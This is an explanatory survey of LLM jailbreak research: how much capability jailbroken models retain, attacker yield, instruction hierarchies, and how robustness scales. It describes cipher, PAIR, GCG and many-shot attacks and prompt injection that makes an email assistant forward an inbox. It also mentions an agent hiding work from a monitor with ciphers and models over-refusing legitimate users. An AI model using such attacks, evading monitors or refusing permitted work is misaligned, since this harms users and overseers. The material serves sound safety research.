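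$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Only questions that the jailbroken model actually answered count towards its accuracy, which keeps the tax separate from the attack success rate.

The tax, meaning the share of accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the PAIR attack, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8% of the problems. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced its accuracy very little. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so an attack that reliably gets past refusals may still be useless.

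If the jailbreak tax (the loss of accuracy in a jailbroken model's answers) were lower for stronger models, capability would make jailbreaks more useful. Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax stayed similarly high for most attacks. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) warned that attacks using ciphers and rare languages, which often got past refusals but produced poor answers, could become a greater threat once models handled those encodings better.

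### Smaller losses in newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility at Anthropic on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers who had worked against Anthropic's real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and planted instructions.

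Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Attackers can improve a jailbreak by changing how they ask the model to work through a problem, so the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. The table gives results for the least capable model and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, with accuracy averaged over all the jailbreaks.

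| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to bioweapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
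| CloningScenarios (gene cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Mean loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, and the mean loss on the other four benchmarks is only 3.5%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 was also more accurate on all five benchmarks than the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, so an attacker gets better answers by jailbreaking the newer model than by using the older one normally.

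Much of the improvement came from better cipher decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, the researchers found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that models were much more likely to answer a question correctly if they had decoded it successfully. Longer disguises reduced accuracy more. Jailbreaks without ciphers substantially reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy but generally lowered the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10%.

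Opus 4.6's mean loss also fell with more thinking effort, from about 11.4% at its ordinary setting to 7.7% at maximum effort. Both figures come from the same trained model, so the difference can't be due to training.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by measuring how much accuracy rises when a model can think before answering. The rise was about 25 percentage points for GPQA Diamond and 1 for WMDP Bio. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. It fits the idea that decoding a disguised question uses up capacity that the model needs to solve it.

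These averages include many jailbreaks that no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so they don't reflect what a real attacker would face. But the strongest attack in the study did get past the filters, and it barely reduced performance.

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why Nikolić's result for the Llama models seems to contradict these findings. PAIR rewrites the request, which may remove information that no model can recover. Zhu's jailbreaks put the original question into a fixed template or cipher, so a model that can decode the prompt has the full question. The jailbreak tax probably shrinks with capability for attacks that hide a question, and shrinks less or not at all for attacks that change it.

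The tax can still be substantial for a strong model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and its GPQA Diamond accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers who keep looking will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Losses on longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested only their own company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for a real project, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers and an early mistake can ruin later steps.

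They ran a preliminary test closer to such a project, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out 30 open-ended biology tasks with tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for an attack built on many examples.

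Much of the difficulty was in hiding the work. Unless the researchers told it to keep using the cipher, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. Even when told, it used the cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. This suggests that the jailbreak tax still protects better against long, monitored tasks than against single questions. A more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better, though, so 40% isn't a reliable minimum. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on degraded answers in arguing that a model is safe to release unless they have tested that model, jailbreak and task.

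### How much an attacker gets

A low attack success rate can hide a large gain for the attacker. The expected yield of a request is the chance that the jailbreak works multiplied by the chance that the answer is then correct:

$$\text{expected yield} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
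|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 20% |
| Normal accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Jailbreak tax | 40% | 5% |
| Accuracy under the jailbreak | 30% | 85.5% |
| Expected yield | 12% | 17.1% |

The stronger model is twice as robust by the usual measure, attack success rate, yet an attacker who makes 100 requests gets about 17 correct answers from it and 12 from the weaker one. Its developer would have to lower that rate to about 14% to bring the number of correct answers down to 12.

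The difference is much larger for a project that needs several correct answers. Suppose it needs five, and the attacker has a universal jailbreak that either works for the whole project or fails. If errors are independent, the chance of success is $0.4 \times 0.3^5$, or about 0.1%, with the weaker model and $0.2 \times 0.855^5$, or about 9%, with the stronger one.

Whether a stronger model yields more depends on how steeply the attack success rate falls as capability rises. In the forecast by Panfilov and colleagues, a human attacker's success rate falls from 89% to 11% as the target's exam score rises from 62% to 95%. Even with no jailbreak tax, and with the exam score standing in for accuracy, the yield would fall from about 55% to 10%. But if robustness barely changes with capability, as the injection competitions suggest for leading models, better answers will raise the yield.

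The attack success rate in this calculation must count only compliance. A judge like StrongREJECT already gives useless answers lower scores, so multiplying its score by accuracy would count the same loss twice. Expected yield also doesn't measure whether the attacker needed the model. Nikolić and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether someone could have found the same information with an internet search.

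### The safety gap in open-weight models

FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) similarly multiplies a model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on related multiple-choice questions. The paper calls the result the model's effective dangerous capabilities. To measure how much safeguards reduce these capabilities, it compares an open-weight model as released with the same model after its refusal training has been removed. The difference between the two scores is the safety gap.

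In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

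The product stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but grew with size in the stripped models, so the gap widened. It also widened in the Qwen-2.5 family. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, says that the gap "often widens as models scale". Two families are too few to show that it always does, and Llama 3.3 70B was an exception to the original models' low compliance.

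The safety gap estimates what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that worked every time and didn't reduce the model's capability. That gain grows with model size, even when the released models' behaviour looks the same under ordinary testing. Dombrowski and colleagues interpret those flat results as a sign that refusal improves with scale along with capability. The gap doesn't measure how easy a model is to jailbreak, because stripping its safeguards requires access to its weights.

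The estimate may be too high because it uses accuracy on harmless questions as a proxy for accuracy on dangerous ones. A model that has learned the textbook facts about a weapon may be much worse at the practical details of making one.

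## Does a jailbreak show that a model is out of control?

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have eventually jailbroken every system they tried to break. Some researchers conclude that developers don't control their models. Others reply that a jailbroken model is under the control of whoever jailbroke it, or that jailbreaks concern people who misuse models and are little evidence about the models' own aims. The disagreement is partly about whose control matters and partly about what training has taught the models.

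### A rule the model seems to know

The simplest argument that a jailbreak shows a lack of control is that developers set out to build a model that would never do certain things, whatever anyone typed, and users can make it do them. Some writers on AI safety go further and call jailbreaks a case of inner misalignment. They mean that training gave the model a different rule from the one its developer intended, and that the two rules produced the same behaviour until someone tried an unusual input.

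They argue first that the intended rule should have been easy to learn. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is simple, it appears throughout much of the text that models are trained on, and skilled researchers have spent years reinforcing it. If models learned human values as easily as some optimists expect, they should have learned this one. Yet models that refused a dangerous request in plain English have answered it when it was translated into Zulu or rephrased in the past tense, though neither change makes the answer less harmful. The same models can usually explain why such requests are harmful, so they seem to understand the rule but act on something narrower, such as cues that were common in their refusal training.

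A model that is fooled by a jailbreak doesn't necessarily have bad values, just as a pharmacist who fills a well-forged prescription hasn't abandoned medical ethics. Many jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, so the model may be gullible but still have the right rule about when to help. This explanation doesn't cover jailbreaks that use a cipher or a string of random-looking characters, which give the model no reason to think the request is harmless.

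It is harder to show that a model knows at the time that it is breaking the rule. A model may recognise a harmful request when someone asks about it directly, but fail to recognise the same request in code. Anthropic's probes detect harmful exchanges from the protected model's internal activity, which suggests that some of the relevant information is often present, but doesn't show that it affects the model's answer. It is therefore plausible that models knowingly break the rule in some jailbreaks, but this is unproven for others.

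### When norms conflict

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière explains how a model might break a rule it understands. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière defines a normative conflict as a situation in which a set of norms requires an agent to do two things but the agent can't do both.

In one of Millière's examples, a student practising for a debate asks the model to argue one side of a morally charged question. Helping could mean writing a persuasive case for discrimination, so helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm even if the student is telling the truth. Attackers can exploit such conflicts, disguise a request, supply examples of compliance or assign the model a role, and they often combine these methods. Millière considers exploiting conflicts the most effective and persistent method, because it turns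 the model's trained helpfulness against its trained harmlessness.

People face such conflicts too. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. Ross called the duty to keep the promise *prima facie*, meaning that it counts for something but can be outweighed by a stronger duty. All things considered, the person ought to prevent the accident. Psychologists have found that people often react to a conflict by intuition, which is one reason con artists succeed. People can also stop and weigh the two sides, though they only sometimes do. Millière argues that language models lack a reliable way to do this, so they follow whichever disposition the prompt activates more strongly. He calls the result "shallow alignment" and thinks that models trained to reason before answering still have the problem.

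A reviewer suggested to Millière that models miss how absurd an attacker's story is. He replies that some successful stories, like the debate, aren't absurd. He adds that models readily call the absurd ones implausible when asked, and that a far-fetched story is rarely enough by itself. But a model that can recognize an absurd story when asked may still not use that ability under attack, and the inner-misalignment argument has the same weakness. The debate example is more convincing because it contains no absurdity for the model to miss.

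Millière also concludes that current alignment methods can't prevent misuse. That is correct if "prevent" means stopping every determined attacker, but it understates the value of defences that raised the time an expert needed to jailbreak a model from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. They did this without giving the model any general ability to reason about norms.

Better moral reasoning might not give developers more control, either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but can't settle which ethical trade-offs a model should make. A model that weighed every case for itself could reach a conclusion its developer rejects, and an attacker could try to argue it into one. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them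 to follow ranked instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result.

### Jailbreaks as a way of controlling a model

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that it makes no sense to infer loss of control from jailbreaks, "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Developers steer a model by training it, and attackers by choosing its input. On this view, the model behaves according to whichever technique someone applied last. Supporters compare it to a ping-pong ball, which keeps changing direction because two people are hitting it, not because it is hard to control.

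*Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) criticised the essay, and commenters on the post debated the essay's claim about jailbreaks. Sam Marks objected that a developer may want a model that never says anything racist, whatever the input. If a little pressure makes it do so, the developer has failed, even though the attacker has succeeded. Another commenter answered that humans are still in control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak. Both are right, because Marks means control by the developer and the other commenter means control by any human.

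The difference matters for the essay's larger claim that people will be able to control even superhuman AI because each generation of controllable systems can help control the next. That plan requires control by the developer in particular. A supervising model that obeys whoever wrote the latest message is no use if the model it supervises can write that message. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt made a related point. He accepted the argument if developers can strongly align each generation with their aims, but thought it might fail if they can only monitor each generation closely enough to avoid catastrophe while using it.

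Belrose replied to Byrnes that the essay's arguments rest on developers' ability to adjust a network directly, and apply to many kinds of AI besides language models. Even if developers could only use prompts, Belrose added, they would be better placed than people who try to control other people, because they can run many controlled experiments on a model. This advantage helps developers find jailbreaks before attackers do. But refusal training also adjusts the network directly, and jailbreaks get past it. A developer with full access to a network may still not know which adjustment will hold up against new inputs.

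Pope and Belrose also argue that it will be easy to give future systems human values, even if those systems think too fast for people to supervise. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that training on human ratings produces systems whose answers the raters like, which may not be the systems the raters would prefer. Jailbreaks add a little support to this objection because they show that a model can give the approved answer throughout training and a different one when the input changes.

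### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes with a model's help. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model tends to do and what its developer intended, and it can cause harm even if every user means well. A jailbreak usually involves misuse, because a person supplies the harmful aim.

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that critics judge safety training by the wrong standard. In their view, its great success was to stop chatbots from insulting ordinary users without provocation. GPT-3 was already good enough for much of what people later did with ChatGPT, but it repeated offensive stereotypes too often for a consumer product. People can still get such text from a chatbot, but only by deliberately jailbreaking it.

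Narayanan and colleagues think safety training offers little protection against anyone with even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open one. They therefore think society should defend the targets, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Safety training works as one layer among several against casual misuse, such as a teenager generating bullying messages. A company can also monitor its service, ban users, and withhold settings that make jailbreaks easier.

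They extend the argument to AI that pursues its own aims. People will use AI to do harm well before any rogue system could, they say, so society needs defences against those people first. They argue that safety training won't provide these defences, so whether it would stop a rogue system is irrelevant. This assumes the same defences would work in both cases. But a misaligned model inside its developer's own network might already have access to code and data that an outside criminal would have to break in to reach.

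The distinction between misuse and misalignment is also less clear for agents. If an injected email makes an assistant send a user's private files to a stranger, the user hasn't misused anything, and the assistant has acted against the person it was meant to serve. Narayanan and colleagues accept this. They liken a chatbot that produces offensive text to a content moderation failure, which is usually minor, and an assistant with access to private data to insecure software, where one failure can do irreversible damage. They expect alignment to become more important as systems gain autonomy. They wrote their essay when Google's chatbot was called Bard, and agents are far more common now. A later essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, adds a few other exceptions, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

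A successful jailbreak is weak evidence about a model's own aims. A well-meaning but gullible model would be easy to jailbreak, while a model with dangerous hidden aims might resist every attempt. Jailbreaks are better evidence about training methods. If refusal training leaves gaps that its developer didn't foresee, similar training may leave gaps in other behaviour, including behaviour that no attacker is trying to exploit.

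### Who is in control

The table separates obedience to the developer from obedience to an attacker.

| | Obeys an attacker | Resists an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise does what its developer intended | An email assistant works correctly until a message tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger | A maths tutor gives hints, as instructed, and withholds the answer however often the student asks for it |
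| Does not do what its developer intended | A criminal downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusal training | A model refuses nearly every request, or pursues aims of its own that outsiders can't change |

Marks would count only the tutor as a success for its developer. By Pope and Belrose's standard, the email assistant and the criminal's model are also under human control. People who worry about rogue AI are mainly concerned with the bottom-right cell. A jailbreak test can't detect that case because it measures only whether a model obeys an attacker. Researchers need separate measures of controllability to find out whether a model that resists attackers also follows its developer.

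A model that gives everyone's instructions equal weight belongs in the top-left cell. If training raises the share of clear instructions it follows from 95% to 99%, whoever writes them, the model becomes easier for its developer and users to direct, and just as much easier for an attacker. When two instructions conflict, the model has to choose between them by something other than their source, such as which came last or which sounds more urgent. An attacker can usually write an instruction that meets both criteria. *The AI Alignment Paradox* makes a related argument, that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious".

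A model that ignores everybody is useless, so a model that is both steerable and robust has to treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training this distinction into OpenAI's models. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, including programs from strangers. To fix this, they ranked the sources of text. The system message, written by the deploying business, came first, then the user's messages, then anything from tools, such as web pages.

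A lower-ranked instruction can fit with the higher-ranked ones or conflict with them. If a business sets up a model to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should do so. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue otherwise. Wallace and colleagues also wanted it to reject instructions that were merely off topic, such as a request to explain a physics equation.

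"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model on lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and on instructions that conflict with them. For instructions that fit, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, which is safe but would stop an agent from following harmless directions that its user wanted it to follow.

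Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained similarly but without them. Robustness rose by as much as 63% on the main tests, while general capabilities stayed about the same. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks.

The jailbreak result is odd because the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked source. If the model went only by source, it should have been more likely to follow them there. The training may instead have taught it to refuse requests that look like attacks, which would also explain why it became more likely to refuse harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

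### Current practice

OpenAI has since added a level, and the order is now its own system messages, the deploying business, the user and finally tools. The Model Spec also places some rules above all of these levels and defaults below them. No business or user can override the top rules, which mostly prohibit contributing to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. A user can change the model's tone implicitly, for example by writing casually, but has to ask explicitly for it to depart from a default such as truthfulness. OpenAI makes this distinction so that the model doesn't become less truthful merely because of how a conversation sounds.

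Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formal rule. Let $F_0$ be all possible responses, and let $S_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th source, starting with the most trusted. At each step,

$$F_i = \begin{cases} F_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{when at least one response is in both sets} \\ F_{i-1} & \text{when none is} \end{cases}$$

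A maths tutor example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates this rule. The business tells the model to help without giving away the answer, so the model can only give hints. The student then asks for just the answer. No response satisfies both instructions, so the model sets aside the student's and gives a hint. If the student had asked for help in Spanish, the model would have followed both instructions by giving a hint in Spanish.

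Taken literally, the rule accepts or rejects everything from one source together, so a student who asked for Spanish and the answer in one message would get neither. In OpenAI's shop example, the model should adopt a customer's closing phrase but refuse free shipping, so it has to split the message into separate instructions and judge each one. This takes more understanding than applying the rule literally, so a capable model may be better at applying the hierarchy once its developer has trained it to try.

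Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that each had a trusted instruction, a blank for an attack and a short program to check the response. The trusted instruction might be to answer only yes or no. A second model, without safeguards, tested attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the results to improve them. Its final attempt filled the blank, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward if the program found that it had followed the trusted instruction. A program did the grading, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well by fooling a judge. Some tasks also contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that wasn't confidential, and refusing these counted as a failure.

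The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model before and after this training, with a bonus for success. They also tested it with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response.

| System | Tasks broken | Successful attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

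The attackers tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded less often. Its GPQA score stayed at 83%, so capability can't explain the improvement. It became slightly less pleasant to use, and its ordinary chat answers beat an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%.

The tasks mostly involved artificial rules about passwords and forbidden words, but the training also carried over to more serious requests. With a written safety policy in its system message, the trained model gave unsafe responses to 0.7% of a set of sensitive conversations, compared with 6.6% before training. When the tasks that penalize refusal were left out of training, the model became a little more robust, but its helpfulness score on those conversations fell from 77% to 61%. This moved it towards the bottom-right cell of the table, where a model resists attackers partly because it resists legitimate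 users too.

The training did not improve the model's handling of conflicts between OpenAI's instructions and the deploying business's, which it still resolved correctly 86% of the time. An attacking model that trained against the finished version also kept getting better at breaking it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a hierarchy with five levels. It points out that published methods stop at three or four and treat all violations alike, although a web page that overrides a safety rule does more damage than one that changes the format of an answer.

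A more basic difficulty for a model is identifying where its text came from. It receives everything as one stream, with special markers showing who wrote each part. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its marker. An attacker who imitates the style of trusted text may therefore gain some of its authority. Even a model that has learned the ranking perfectly could follow the wrong party's instructions because it misidentified who wrote them.

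### Limits that apply to everyone

Developers don't need to rank users for some requests, because they want the model to refuse everyone. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat such limits as a separate goal, which they call capability control. Alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would forbid certain outputs in any context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits to everyone, even a real scientist with a good reason to ask.

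In principle, this would remove the kind of conflict that Millière describes, because the model would have nothing to weigh. But something still has to recognise the forbidden output, which is difficult because much of the knowledge behind a weapon also has peaceful uses, and a model may work out harmful details from harmless facts. Attackers can work around a narrow limit, while a broad one also blocks legitimate uses. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend combining controls on training data, on the model and on the system around it. They also conjecture that enforcing such limits causes most of the performance loss from alignment training, but this is hard to test because developers usually train for both goals at once.

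Fixed limits also do little against many prompt injections. An attacker might send a message instructing the model to forward an email, but the developer can't forbid forwarding because users ask for it too.

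## Does capability itself make a model robust?

Comparing released models can't show whether capability itself makes a model robust, because other things change along with capability. A more capable model usually comes out later, so its developer has had more time to train it against known attacks. It often comes from a richer company with a larger safety team, and it may have better filters around it. An experiment has to vary capability and hold these other factors fixed. Researchers have come closest by comparing different sizes of the same model and by giving one model more time to reason before it answers.

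### How a comparison of companies can mislead

The invented figures below describe three developers with three models each. Capability is an exam score, and robustness is the percentage of attacks that fail. The last two columns give robustness in two possible markets with the same exam scores.

| Developer | Capability of its models | Robustness, market 1 | Robustness, market 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
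| A | 40, 50, 60 | 70, 80, 90 | 50, 50, 50 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 60, 70, 80 | 70, 70, 70 |
| C | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70 | 90, 90, 90 |
| Correlation across all nine models | | 0 | 0.71 |

In market 1, each developer's models gain ten points of robustness for every ten points of capability. The overall correlation is still zero, because the developers with more capable models do less defensive work. Three of the models score 60 on the exam, but their robustness is 90, 70 or 50 depending on the developer.

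In market 2, capability makes no difference to robustness at any developer. The correlation of 0.71 appears only because the developers with the most capable models also defend them best. Capability could therefore have a real effect despite the weak correlations from the injection competitions, and the strong correlation that Panfilov and colleagues found could come partly from something other than capability.

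Comparing each model only with others from the same developer would give the right answer in both invented markets, but comparisons within real families are harder to interpret. In the 2026 injection competition, the more capable Claude models were more robust. However, Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of the models and left it on for Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three Claude models, so the comparison varied the reasoning mode as well as the model.

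A similar problem arose in research on chatbots' manner. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that reasoning models scored much worse than separately trained chat models on a trait it calls "warm restraint". Reasoning itself did not seem to be the cause. When the researchers switched it on and off in 11 models, none got significantly worse with it on, and three got better.

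### Changing only the size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, compares models that differ mainly in size. One of its two model families, Pythia, suits this comparison because its developers trained every size on the same text. The researchers used ten Pythia models, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. The other family, Qwen2.5, is much more capable, but its developers have published less about its training.

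The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels. The tasks included detecting spam emails and checking whether two passwords matched. The attacker added a short string of tokens to the input and succeeded if the classifier switched from the right label to the wrong one. Every input had a right label, so these tests needed no judge. The researchers excluded inputs that the model had misclassified before the attack, so ordinary mistakes didn't count toward the attack success rate.

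Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG, a gradient search attack, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of saying which of two words was longer. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

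Size is only a proxy for capability, and it may add little capability on easy tasks. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly before any attack. But this can't fully explain why larger models aren't always more robust. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by similar amounts on film reviews (about 86% to 96%) and word lengths (about 88% to 96%), but size improved robustness only on the reviews.

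Howe and colleagues also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and robustness increased with each step up in model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had received safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones learned more from it.

### Adding the same safety training

They tested that idea with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the right answers. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

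This adversarial training took little computation compared with pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. In one test on spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, an attack of the same strength succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Whether larger models benefited more depends on how one measures the training. They needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation, and they needed more in total than small models did. Suppose a model ten times as large needs a third as many rounds. Each round takes about ten times as much computation, so the total is still more than three times as high. When training was measured as a share of each model's pretraining computation,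 all sizes improved at similar rates, so larger models kept any lead they started with but didn't extend it.

Learning from fewer examples is useful when examples are scarce, as they are for jailbreaks that skilled people have to invent. It matters less when a program can generate thousands of attacks and the main limit is computation.

Larger models were also better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those used in training, but not attacks that differed a lot. The training attacks put their string at the end of the input. When the string was moved to 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size resisted reliably.

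In one exception, training on a weak attack that used random strings made small models somewhat better at resisting GCG but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had not yet learned the simple lesson that strange prompt endings are suspicious, and that the large models needed harder examples to improve.

### The race between attack and defence

Attackers can also spend more computation, and their success rose smoothly as they did. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If $D$ is the computation spent on training and $A$ is the computation the attacker needs, the relation is roughly

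$$A \propto D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training forces the attacker to double their spending too. Every slope in the spam experiment was below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much only forces the attacker to spend twice as much. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

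For any given share of pretraining computation used for adversarial training, attackers had to use a larger share against larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude only that defence could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and this trend continues. Their evidence comes from small classifiers and a few kinds of attack.

The slopes also don't account for how often the defender and the attacker must spend compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's figure covers an attack on a single input. This favours the defender if every input needs a fresh attack, but a universal jailbreak lets the attacker reuse one attack across many requests.

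### Giving the same model more time to reason

Users can often choose how much effort a reasoning model spends before it answers. More effort makes the model better at mathematics and many other tasks without changing its training. Comparing one model at different effort levels therefore avoids most of the problems of comparing different models.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on the early OpenAI reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

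In many of the tests, the model had instructions to ignore everything between two tags and solve the arithmetic problem that followed. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second model rewrote the attack after each failure. In most cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

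One published example of o1's reasoning shows how this can work. The model notes that the text between the tags contains repeated instructions to answer 42, and it considers doing so. It then returns to the instruction to ignore that text and multiplies 66 by 53.

More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. With very little reasoning, the model could not work out that the attacker wanted it to multiply by seven, so the attack failed. With a little more, it did what the attacker wanted, and with more still, it recognised that it shouldn't.

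The results for harmful requests were mixed. Against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 requests, robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But when an attacking model could rewrite each request and try again, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how much the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the rules. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information, which the rules may have allowed. The judge still counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it was relevant to the original request.

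Their test with human attackers is less open to that problem, because expert reviewers judged whether the model had broken its rules. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
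|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the middle three levels are indistinguishable, but the difference between the highest and lowest is probably not due to chance.

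The bottom row exaggerates the benefit. The prompts tried on level 1 all came from higher levels, where the model was harder to break, while those tried on level 5 all came from lower levels. Dziemian and colleagues later found that attacks that beat a more robust model tend to work better on other models, so level 1 was probably tested with stronger prompts. Sixty of the 80 prompts were the same for both levels, which limits the distortion.

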